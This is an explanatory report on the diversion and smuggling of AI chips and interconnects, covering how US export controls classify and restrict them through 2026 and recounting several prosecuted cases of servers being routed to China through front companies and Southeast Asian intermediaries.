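# Diversion of AI Chips and Interconnects, and Alternative Hardware for Open-Weight Models

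## What hardware is at stake, and what counts as diversion?

Large AI models run on data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many thousands of calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia sells most of them, and its rivals include AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese firm Huawei. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable chips to China since October 2022, and later extended the restrictions to more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, says in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that they are needed because China uses such chips to speed up military planning, run autonomous military systems and do calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons. The controls depend on chips staying with authorised buyers, and some chips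 have gone elsewhere. Newspapers tend to call this smuggling, but diversion is a wider term that includes cases in which nothing crosses a border.

These chips are used for training and inference. In training, a program feeds a model large quantities of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the results improve. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. It has overtaken training as the dominant workload, according to the chief executive's letter in Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026). An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer has little control over who uses it, so in practice users are limited by their access to hardware, above all hardware with enough memory.

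The legal trade is so large that an illicit order worth $50 million would barely show in Nvidia's sales figures. The company's data-centre sales came to $194 billion in the year to January 2026. In the quarter to July 2026, its revenue across all businesses was $96.2 billion, slightly more than double the figure a year earlier.

### Cards, servers and racks

The smallest unit is one GPU, either a card that plugs into a slot or a module that bolts onto a larger board. A student carried six of them, each about the size of a Nintendo Switch handheld games console, from Singapore to China among personal belongings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

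A baseboard usually holds eight modules. In one smuggling case that The Wire China describes, a buyer ordered 300 baseboards with a total of 800 Nvidia H100 GPUs and 1,600 of the newer H200s from the computer maker Lenovo for $55.6 million. That is eight GPUs per board, at roughly $185,000 a board and $23,000 a GPU. A baseboard becomes a complete server when it is combined with ordinary processors, memory, network adapters, power supplies and cooling.

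The largest standard unit is the rack. Nvidia began selling a liquid-cooled rack with its 2024 Blackwell generation that joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into what is effectively one computer. Nvidia's *Business*, the opening chapter of its annual filing with US securities regulators, describes the data-centre products as "rack-scale systems, subsystems, or modules". It helps to check which of these a news report or charge sheet refers to, because 300 "units" could be 300 single GPUs, 300 eight-GPU servers (2,400 GPUs) or 300 racks (21,600 GPUs).

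The largest AI models do not fit in one GPU's memory, and training one in a reasonable time takes thousands of GPUs, which split the work and constantly exchange intermediate results over interconnects. Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs directly, so their data can bypass the slower route through the main processor. In a Blackwell rack, NVLink connects all 72 GPUs. Between servers, data travels over InfiniBand, a networking standard used in supercomputers, or over fast versions of Ethernet, the standard used in offices. Both need adapters, cables and switches.

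Nvidia also sells all of this networking hardware. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, reports networking revenue of $31.4 billion in the year to January 2026, about a sixth of data-centre revenue and up from $13.0 billion the year before. Someone building a cluster outside official channels faces separate problems with the two layers. The NVLink connections are part of the baseboard or rack, so they come with the GPUs. The switches and cables between servers are separate products with their own sellers and paperwork.

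### From the chip factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other firms to make them. For a GPU that shipped in 2025, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made the logic die, the silicon that does the calculating. The high-bandwidth memory beside the die came from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, the only three producers listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. TSMC then joined the die and memory in a single package. In Epoch AI's model, TSMC makes the die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet handle assembly and testing.

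For much of this time Nvidia owns the goods, although they are in other companies' buildings. It buys memory itself and counts raw materials, half-finished chips and finished products as its own inventory, which totaled $31.6 billion on 26 July 2026. The records at this stage are the orders, stock counts and test results that any manufacturer and its subcontractors would keep. Few firms are involved, and they know one another well.

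Nvidia divides its buyers into direct customers, who buy from the company, and indirect customers, who buy through direct customers. Direct customers include server makers, distributors, cloud companies and AI developers. Sales to them are concentrated, with two direct customers accounting for 22% and 14% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026.

Many more companies are involved in the later steps of the supply chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the sales channels. Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia or from server makers such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Gigabyte or Super Micro. Others buy from resellers, which are smaller firms spread around the world. The resellers buy from a handful of large distributors, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, which seldom sell to end customers themselves. Each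 company that buys a GPU owns it for a time and keeps its own invoices, so no single firm necessarily has all of them.

Nvidia's published accounts don't show where its chips end up. They sort revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of revenue in the year to January 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre part of those sales went to end customers based in the United States and Europe.

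A freight forwarder may then take the server abroad without owning it. According to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's summary of the US rules, a forwarder is an agent that one of the main parties authorises to arrange the export, including transport. BIS expects the forwarder to agree with the exporter on who will file the export declaration, and to keep the exporter's instructions and its own written authorisation on file. The University of Pittsburgh warns in its trade compliance advice that an exporter is still responsible for violations by a forwarder acting as its agent.

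Export is the best-documented stage in a GPU's movement. The export declaration goes electronically to the US government before the goods leave. BIS, the customs service and the Census Bureau can read it, but the public cannot. The carrier issues an air waybill or a bill of lading, which describes the goods and names the parties. The warehouse that receives the goods should log what arrives. Exporters must keep their records for five years, according to BIS's *Exporter's Responsibility*.

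Chips become harder to trace once they reach a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the quantities BIS has from licence applications and export filings are totals of past shipments and do not show what a data centre holds today. The general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log either, although data centres in one special approval programme, for "validated end users", must keep such logs and report twice a year. A cloud provider may also own the servers and rent them to a customer whose name need not appear on any shipping document.

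According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the goods. Warning signs in a transaction create a duty to ask questions, and a seller may not avoid knowledge by ignoring them. US rules still bind the reseller wherever it is, because the legal duty attaches to the goods. However, enforcing that duty against a small company on another continent may require a foreign government's help.

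### Theft, diversion, re-export, seizure and substitution

A GPU can leave this path in several ways, and public discussion often runs them together. The examples below are invented.

Diversion means moving controlled hardware to a destination, user or use other than the one declared or authorised. BIS distinguishes several roles in a sale: the purchaser, the intermediate consignee who handles the goods on the way, the ultimate consignee who receives them, and the end user who operates them. Typically, someone has given false information about one of these, or information that was true on the day of sale has stopped being true. For example, a firm might order forty servers for its own data centre, then hand them over a month after delivery to a local subsidiary of a blacklisted company. This counts as a transfer even if the servers never leave the country, because BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer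 (in-country)* (2016) defines one as "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country.

By that definition, hardware can be diverted without being moved. BIS gives the example of a cloud provider that starts using chips it already has to train AI models for a company headquartered in China. Those involved may need a licence if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

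BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines re-export as the shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. It is common and often needs no permission, as BIS's *What is a reexport?* explains, but re-exporting without a licence is an offence where the rules require one. US rules can apply even to a server that has never been in America, because they cover certain foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content or were made using American technology. A university might lawfully buy a GPU server, replace it three years later and sell the old one to a laboratory in a restricted country, with honest paperwork and without considering US export rules. Although nobody lied to the manufacturer, the sale is an unlicensed re-export. It is also a diversion, because nobody authorised the new destination. The forty servers two streets away are a diversion but not a re-export.

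Transshipment means sending goods through an intermediate country. Most of it is lawful and routine. It becomes part of a diversion when the declared destination is only an intermediate stop.

Theft is taking hardware without the owner's consent, as when a gang steals six servers from a lorry outside an airport warehouse. A victim of theft notices the loss and calls the police, whereas the seller in a diversion has been paid and may not know that anything is wrong, so someone else has to discover it.

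Seizure occurs when a state takes possession of hardware under powers it claims. For example, a government in a dispute with a neighbouring country might issue a decree and post guards at a data centre owned by that country's companies. The word also covers confiscation that prevents diversion, such as when customs officers take GPUs on their way to a prohibited buyer.

Substitution involves no controlled GPUs. For example, an insurance company that cannot buy Nvidia servers might run an open-weight model on accelerators from a domestic designer. Tracing every GPU that Nvidia has sold would not detect this.

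### Who looks outside official channels

Organisations in China have the most obvious motive for diversion, because they want the hardware and the legal supply is small. By the end of January 2026 Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre computing market. US licensing contributed to this, as did the Chinese government, which had discouraged customers from buying Nvidia's products. The would-be buyers include universities as well as technology companies. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, lists one Chinese university that has supplied a marine design institute belonging to a state-owned defence manufacturer. Another, Minzu University of China, awarded a contract for a facial recognition server as part of a "smart classroom" project. These cases show that knowing the buyer is a university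 reveals little about how the hardware will be used.

Sanctioned states are a second group, though the evidence about them is limited. US controls target Iran and Russia as well as China (Fortune, 2026), and chips have certainly reached the Russian arms industry. But the smuggled chips that Fortune describes in Russian cruise missiles are commodity parts, not $23,000 GPUs, so they are weak evidence of a Russian market for AI servers.

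Traders are also involved, and may want GPUs only to resell them. Tom's Hardware, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that more than 70 distributors openly advertised restricted Nvidia chips online, many promising delivery within weeks and some offering entire servers. Sellers may not have the chips they advertise, and several may be offering the same consignment, so the number of distributors is a poor guide to volume. The open advertising does suggest that sellers expected to find customers and had little fear of being seen.

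An AI chip that costs as much as a car and fits in hand luggage is worth stealing whoever the final buyer is, even to ordinary criminals with no interest in AI or export law.

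## Which exports do the controls restrict?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods with both civil and military uses. They may require a US licence for a sale because of the item, its destination, its recipient or its intended use. An exporter first finds the item's classification on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalogue of controlled goods. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090, and the boards and computers that contain them come under 4A090.

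BIS can still approve an export that requires a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", it will normally refuse the application. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application without presuming that it should be refused.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS measures computing speed as total processing performance (TPP). The current limits date from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The formula is:

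TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and most of an AI model's computation consists of these operations. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels this out. If the result still differs between bit lengths, the rule uses the highest. Data sheets often also list a doubled speed for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the rule uses the ordinary speed.

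Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the speed halves, so the TPP is almost the same.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres, excluding dies made with older, flat transistors. The H100's die is 814 mm², which gives a density of 19.4.

A data-centre chip falls into the upper tier of 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Without the density test, a designer could split one controlled processor into several smaller ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and a buyer could join them up again. Chips for other markets, such as gaming cards, come under 3A090 only if their TPP is at least 4,800.

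Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below these limits. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. Its die is the same size as the H100's, with much of the circuitry disabled, and its density is 2.9. The lower tier of 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls just below the TPP threshold in the first case and the density threshold in the second.

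However, the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s) compared with 3,350. Faster memory is valuable for inference, but neither TPP nor density measures it. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth. The EAR allow BIS to impose a licence requirement on a company by informing it, so a chip below the published limits may still need one. BIS began granting H20 licences in August 2025.

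### The interconnect limit of 2022

The original rule of October 2022 also had a TPP threshold of 4,800, but it controlled only chips that could also exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then its main data-centre GPU, met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. The bandwidth condition targeted the clusters that train large models, where a chip with slow links should be less useful. It also exempted fast chips that people mostly use singly.

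Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with NVLink bandwidth cut to 400 GB/s but the same AI computing speed.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | NVLink speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
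| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The cut reduced the chips' usefulness by less than it reduced their bandwidth, because it slowed only the traffic inside a server. Traffic between servers was already slower, typically about 50 GB/s per GPU, and the limit did not affect it. BIS dropped the bandwidth condition in 2023 and added the density test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Chinese firms had a year to buy them before that change. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, using software written to make the most of the slower links.

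### Switches, adapters and cables

NVLink hardware built into a controlled board or rack falls under 4A090 with the rest of the machine. A switch sold separately moves data and does little of the arithmetic that TPP measures, so its classification depends on its other features unless it contains a chip that reaches the 3A090 thresholds.

Many data-centre switches and adapters fall under the telecommunications and encryption entries (numbers beginning with 5A). The least restricted of these items can be exported to most civilian buyers without a licence. An older and stricter entry, 4A003.g, covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 GB/s. Modern InfiniBand ports are about 25 times faster than that, so a classification dispute would depend on whether the equipment was "specially designed" for that purpose. The entry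 does not cover passive cables or network access controllers. Sellers classify their own products and can ask BIS for a ruling.

For an ordinary buyer, the controls on networking equipment are much looser than those on GPUs. They are stricter if the buyer is on the Entity List, or if the equipment is for a supercomputer in China, which a separate end-use rule covers.

### Restricted buyers and foreign-made goods

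The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from departments including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides whom to add. Each entry states which items need a licence, often everything subject to the EAR, and how BIS will review applications. A supplier may therefore need a licence to sell a listed company a network cable that an unlisted company in the same country could buy without one. The requirement applies whether the listed party is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user.

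Some entries carry a "footnote 4", which extends the restriction to products made abroad with US technology. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, with this footnote. Chip factories abroad then needed a US licence to send them chips, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

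A company can also need a licence for AI chips even if it isn't on any list. This requirement covers every company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It therefore covers a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia as well as its parent in Beijing. In 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance summarised by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) that this rule predates the 2025 changes.

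US export controls still apply to controlled goods after they leave the country, and they also cover foreign-made items with enough controlled American content. Foreign-made items below the threshold, usually 25% of the item's value, are normally exempt as *de minimis*. The foreign direct product rule matters more, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. It covers certain items made abroad using specified American technology or software, or in a factory whose major equipment was made using such technology. Advanced chip factories depend on American machines and software, so in practice nearly all leading AI chips fall under US rules.

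BIS has widened this reach several times. In December 2024 it created new controls on high-bandwidth memory and extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made items, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025 it expanded the list of destinations covered by the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips (Faegre Drinker, 2025). That rule now applies to shipments to anywhere in the world.

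### What a seller must know

A company that ships an H100 to Shanghai without a licence violates the export controls even if it didn't know about them, and the government can impose a civil penalty without proving intent. The company's knowledge matters when the licence requirement depends on facts that are not on the shipping label, such as the buyer's plans or a later resale.

The EAR defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. Suppose a trading company founded last month orders 100 GPU servers, cannot name a data centre with enough power to run them, and asks for delivery to a freight forwarder. A salesperson who asks no questions about the order cannot safely rely on ignorance as a defence.

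BIS publishes "red flags" of this kind and added eight in December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A seller who asks about a red flag and receives convincing forgeries in reply has a reasonable defence against any charge that depends on knowledge. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also show that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

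### The diffusion rule of January 2025

Until 2025, the licence requirement for advanced chips covered China and several dozen other countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, would have extended it to the whole world. Close allies would have been largely exempt, and most other countries would have had a national allowance of about 790 million TPP up to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that data-centre companies could apply for approved status, after which their chips would no longer count against the host country's allowance. The rule would also have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

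Companies had 120 days to comply. In May 2025, as that period was ending, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and several US partners had objected to it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS's 2026 guidance clarified that the promise not to enforce had never covered sales to companies with headquarters or parents in China.

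### Case-by-case review for China from January 2026

On 15 January 2026, a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of some chips to China and Macau. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s that were already on sale in the United States. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is just below both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200 is well above them, at about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s.

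The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country. The buyer must check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. The application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

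The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports from third countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. Under the rules as written, a Chinese firm has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

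### The rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a GPU could generally rent one abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule keeps most of that position. It restricts the hardware that a data centre uses to provide the rental, rather than treating the rental itself as an export.

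BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026; RIN 0694-AK50) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in D:5 countries or Macau. The requirement applies to such data centres "wherever located", although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described it as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries.

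"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Reaching that takes about 758 H100s or H200s (95 eight-GPU servers), or between four and five 72-GPU Blackwell racks. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s was nearly three times the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds "linked data centers" together, so splitting the work between buildings doesn't avoid the threshold if the sites operate as a unified whole. The firm also notes that the *de minimis* exemption for foreign products does not apply here.

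The restriction continues after delivery. If a Thai data centre bought 2,000 H200s for local customers and a year later rented half of them to a Chinese company, it would need a licence for the change of use, even if someone else had imported the chips. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop, are exempt.

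The same rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one. According to BIS's summary, the exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American company renting large amounts of computing to Chinese customers there would still face the data-centre rule.

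BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer, or its parent company, is in a country to which exports need a licence. It also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

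Some of these restrictions may change. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text, unusually, to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule came out as President Trump left for a summit in China and the Commerce Department faced accusations of ignoring smuggling. One case behind those accusations involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. On 20 November Trump went further than the rule and said that the United States would not allow data centres to go to other countries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip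 Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). He gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his officials.

### China's own limits

The Chinese government also restricts imports, so a US licence alone does not get a chip into mainland China. In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for a shortage of training hardware, with self-sufficiency still the aim. The first deliveries followed in August under case-by-case import licences. The US licensed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*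 (James, 2026).

By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips can arrive there under a licence for China but still need Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, though several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s and small quantities had entered through intermediaries. It reportedly wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference and reserve Nvidia's for training.

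The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed sources and is hard to check. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, were $2.4 billion in its third quarter. At $23,000 each, that would pay for only about 104,000 GPUs. Mainland prices do suggest that the import limits are holding back real demand. One of AsiaOne's unnamed sources said an eight-GPU H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan there by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia has since stopped shipping Hopper chips to China.

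Chinese companies have turned to a weaker product that meets the US limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of those orders, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026).

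## How are shipments diverted before they reach the declared buyer?

Until November 2026, a US distributor could generally sell an H100 server to another American company, or ship one to an independent firm in Malaysia, without an export licence. The same server needed a licence if it was going to China, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere. A false statement about the buyer or destination could therefore make a prohibited export look permitted, and the main US prosecutions involve such statements.

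The alleged schemes follow a common pattern. An authorised seller makes what looks like a lawful sale to a front company, which hides the real customer. The front company, or someone working with it, gives false information about the goods or who will use them. The goods then travel to an intermediate country, usually Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and on to a buyer in China.

The schemes differ in who exports the goods. If the front company is American, the first sale is domestic, and the front company files the export declaration. If the supposed buyer is abroad, the seller is usually the exporter and has more reason to check where the goods are going.

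### American front companies

Prosecutors allege that the owners of Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a property deal, used it to buy GPUs and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, equivalent by TPP to about 126 H100s. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. More than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China allegedly funded the scheme.

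The GPUs came from an Alabama electronics company owned by one of the four defendants. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes the company as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. If the allegations are true, the seller knew where the goods were going, so questioning by its own staff would not have prevented the diversion. All four defendants are charged with smuggling, conspiracy to launder money, and violating the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the legal basis for the EAR.

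ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, near Los Angeles, was founded shortly after the first chip controls took effect in October 2022. Prosecutors allege that the two people who ran it exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs to China up to July 2025. The GPUs included H100s, according to Freifeld, a Reuters journalist. At least 21 shipments went to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. When the named recipient is a forwarder, it is hard to tell who will use the goods.

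None of the companies that received the goods paid for them, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China*. ALX was instead paid by companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese firm in January 2024. Export records alone would not have revealed this. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) notes that the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left, because the declared destinations did not require licences at the time.

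A much larger case followed in October 2026, when federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in the City of Industry, California. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses Lui of using false paperwork to send servers worth more than $300 million to China through third countries. An FBI official quoted there alleges that the customer was the Chinese government. Lui is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money.

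Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that the alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024 and went through Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, which is unusual because shipping companies do not normally buy what they carry. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, which would hold roughly 8,500 GPUs if each had the usual eight.

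### Inside the Houston case

The Houston investigation, which prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, gives the fullest account of what can happen between purchase and export. On 10 October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) describes Hao Global as a shell company.

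Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. At $23,000 each, that would be about 7,000 GPUs. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated in China.

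The Wire China reports that the department also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty. The allegations against them come from sworn statements by two BIS special agents. One of these, *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), traces the purchases of an unnamed Houston company that closely matches Hao Global. The unnamed company bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs from a large US technology company. At least $1.5 million of its funding came directly from a Hong Kong logistics company, and other money came indirectly from companies in China, sometimes through front companies.

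In March 2025 some of these GPUs went from the seller's distribution centre to a New York warehouse, at the request of a logistics company in China. The company's orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. At several US warehouses, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that agents believe is fictitious, and the export declarations described the goods as ordinary components. Gong allegedly hired some of the workers. One told agents he had suspected the job "was not a good thing" because he had seen online videos about the export ban.

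In February 2025 BIS seized a shipment of the network's GPU baseboards in Atlanta because of incorrect shipping information, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Hsu's exports nevertheless continued until May. That month a representative of a US logistics company told agents that pallets of GPUs were in its New Jersey warehouse. On 12 May agents, one of them undercover, visited the warehouse and saw people changing the labels. Federal agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*.

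The intended recipient thought the undercover agent had stolen the GPUs. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the second agent's statement, describes an offer of $1 million for their release, provided someone inspected them first. Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly helped supply the inspectors after agreeing to make sure they did not say the goods were for China. When BIS gave formal notice that it was holding the equipment, Yuan and others allegedly prepared a false account of who the customer was.

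The United States seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the operation. Even if all of it came from Hsu's $160 million, much of the hardware probably left the country.

### An order that two companies questioned

In a case that prosecutors brought in March 2026, the supposed customers were in Thailand and no GPUs changed hands. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* accuses Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of conspiring from May 2023 to obtain servers for China. In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers from a California manufacturer on behalf of a Thai company, for about $170 million. Six hundred of them contained a controlled chip. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and paid more than $20 million towards the order in January 2024.

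The plan went wrong when English asked the manufacturer to copy Zheng and Kelly on an email discussion of its compliance review. The manufacturer replied that Zheng's company was in China, and that it was "odd" for nobody from the Thai buyer to be on the thread. The chip maker then tried to confirm who would use the servers in Thailand but could not, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 English tried to order another 500 servers for a second Thai company, but that failed too.

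Kelly, Zheng and English face charges of conspiring to smuggle goods and violate export controls, and text messages form much of the evidence. In March 2024 Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that referred to customers in China. Zheng allegedly answered, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Other messages may help the defence. English wrote, "Only thing I ask is nothing illegally is going on", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

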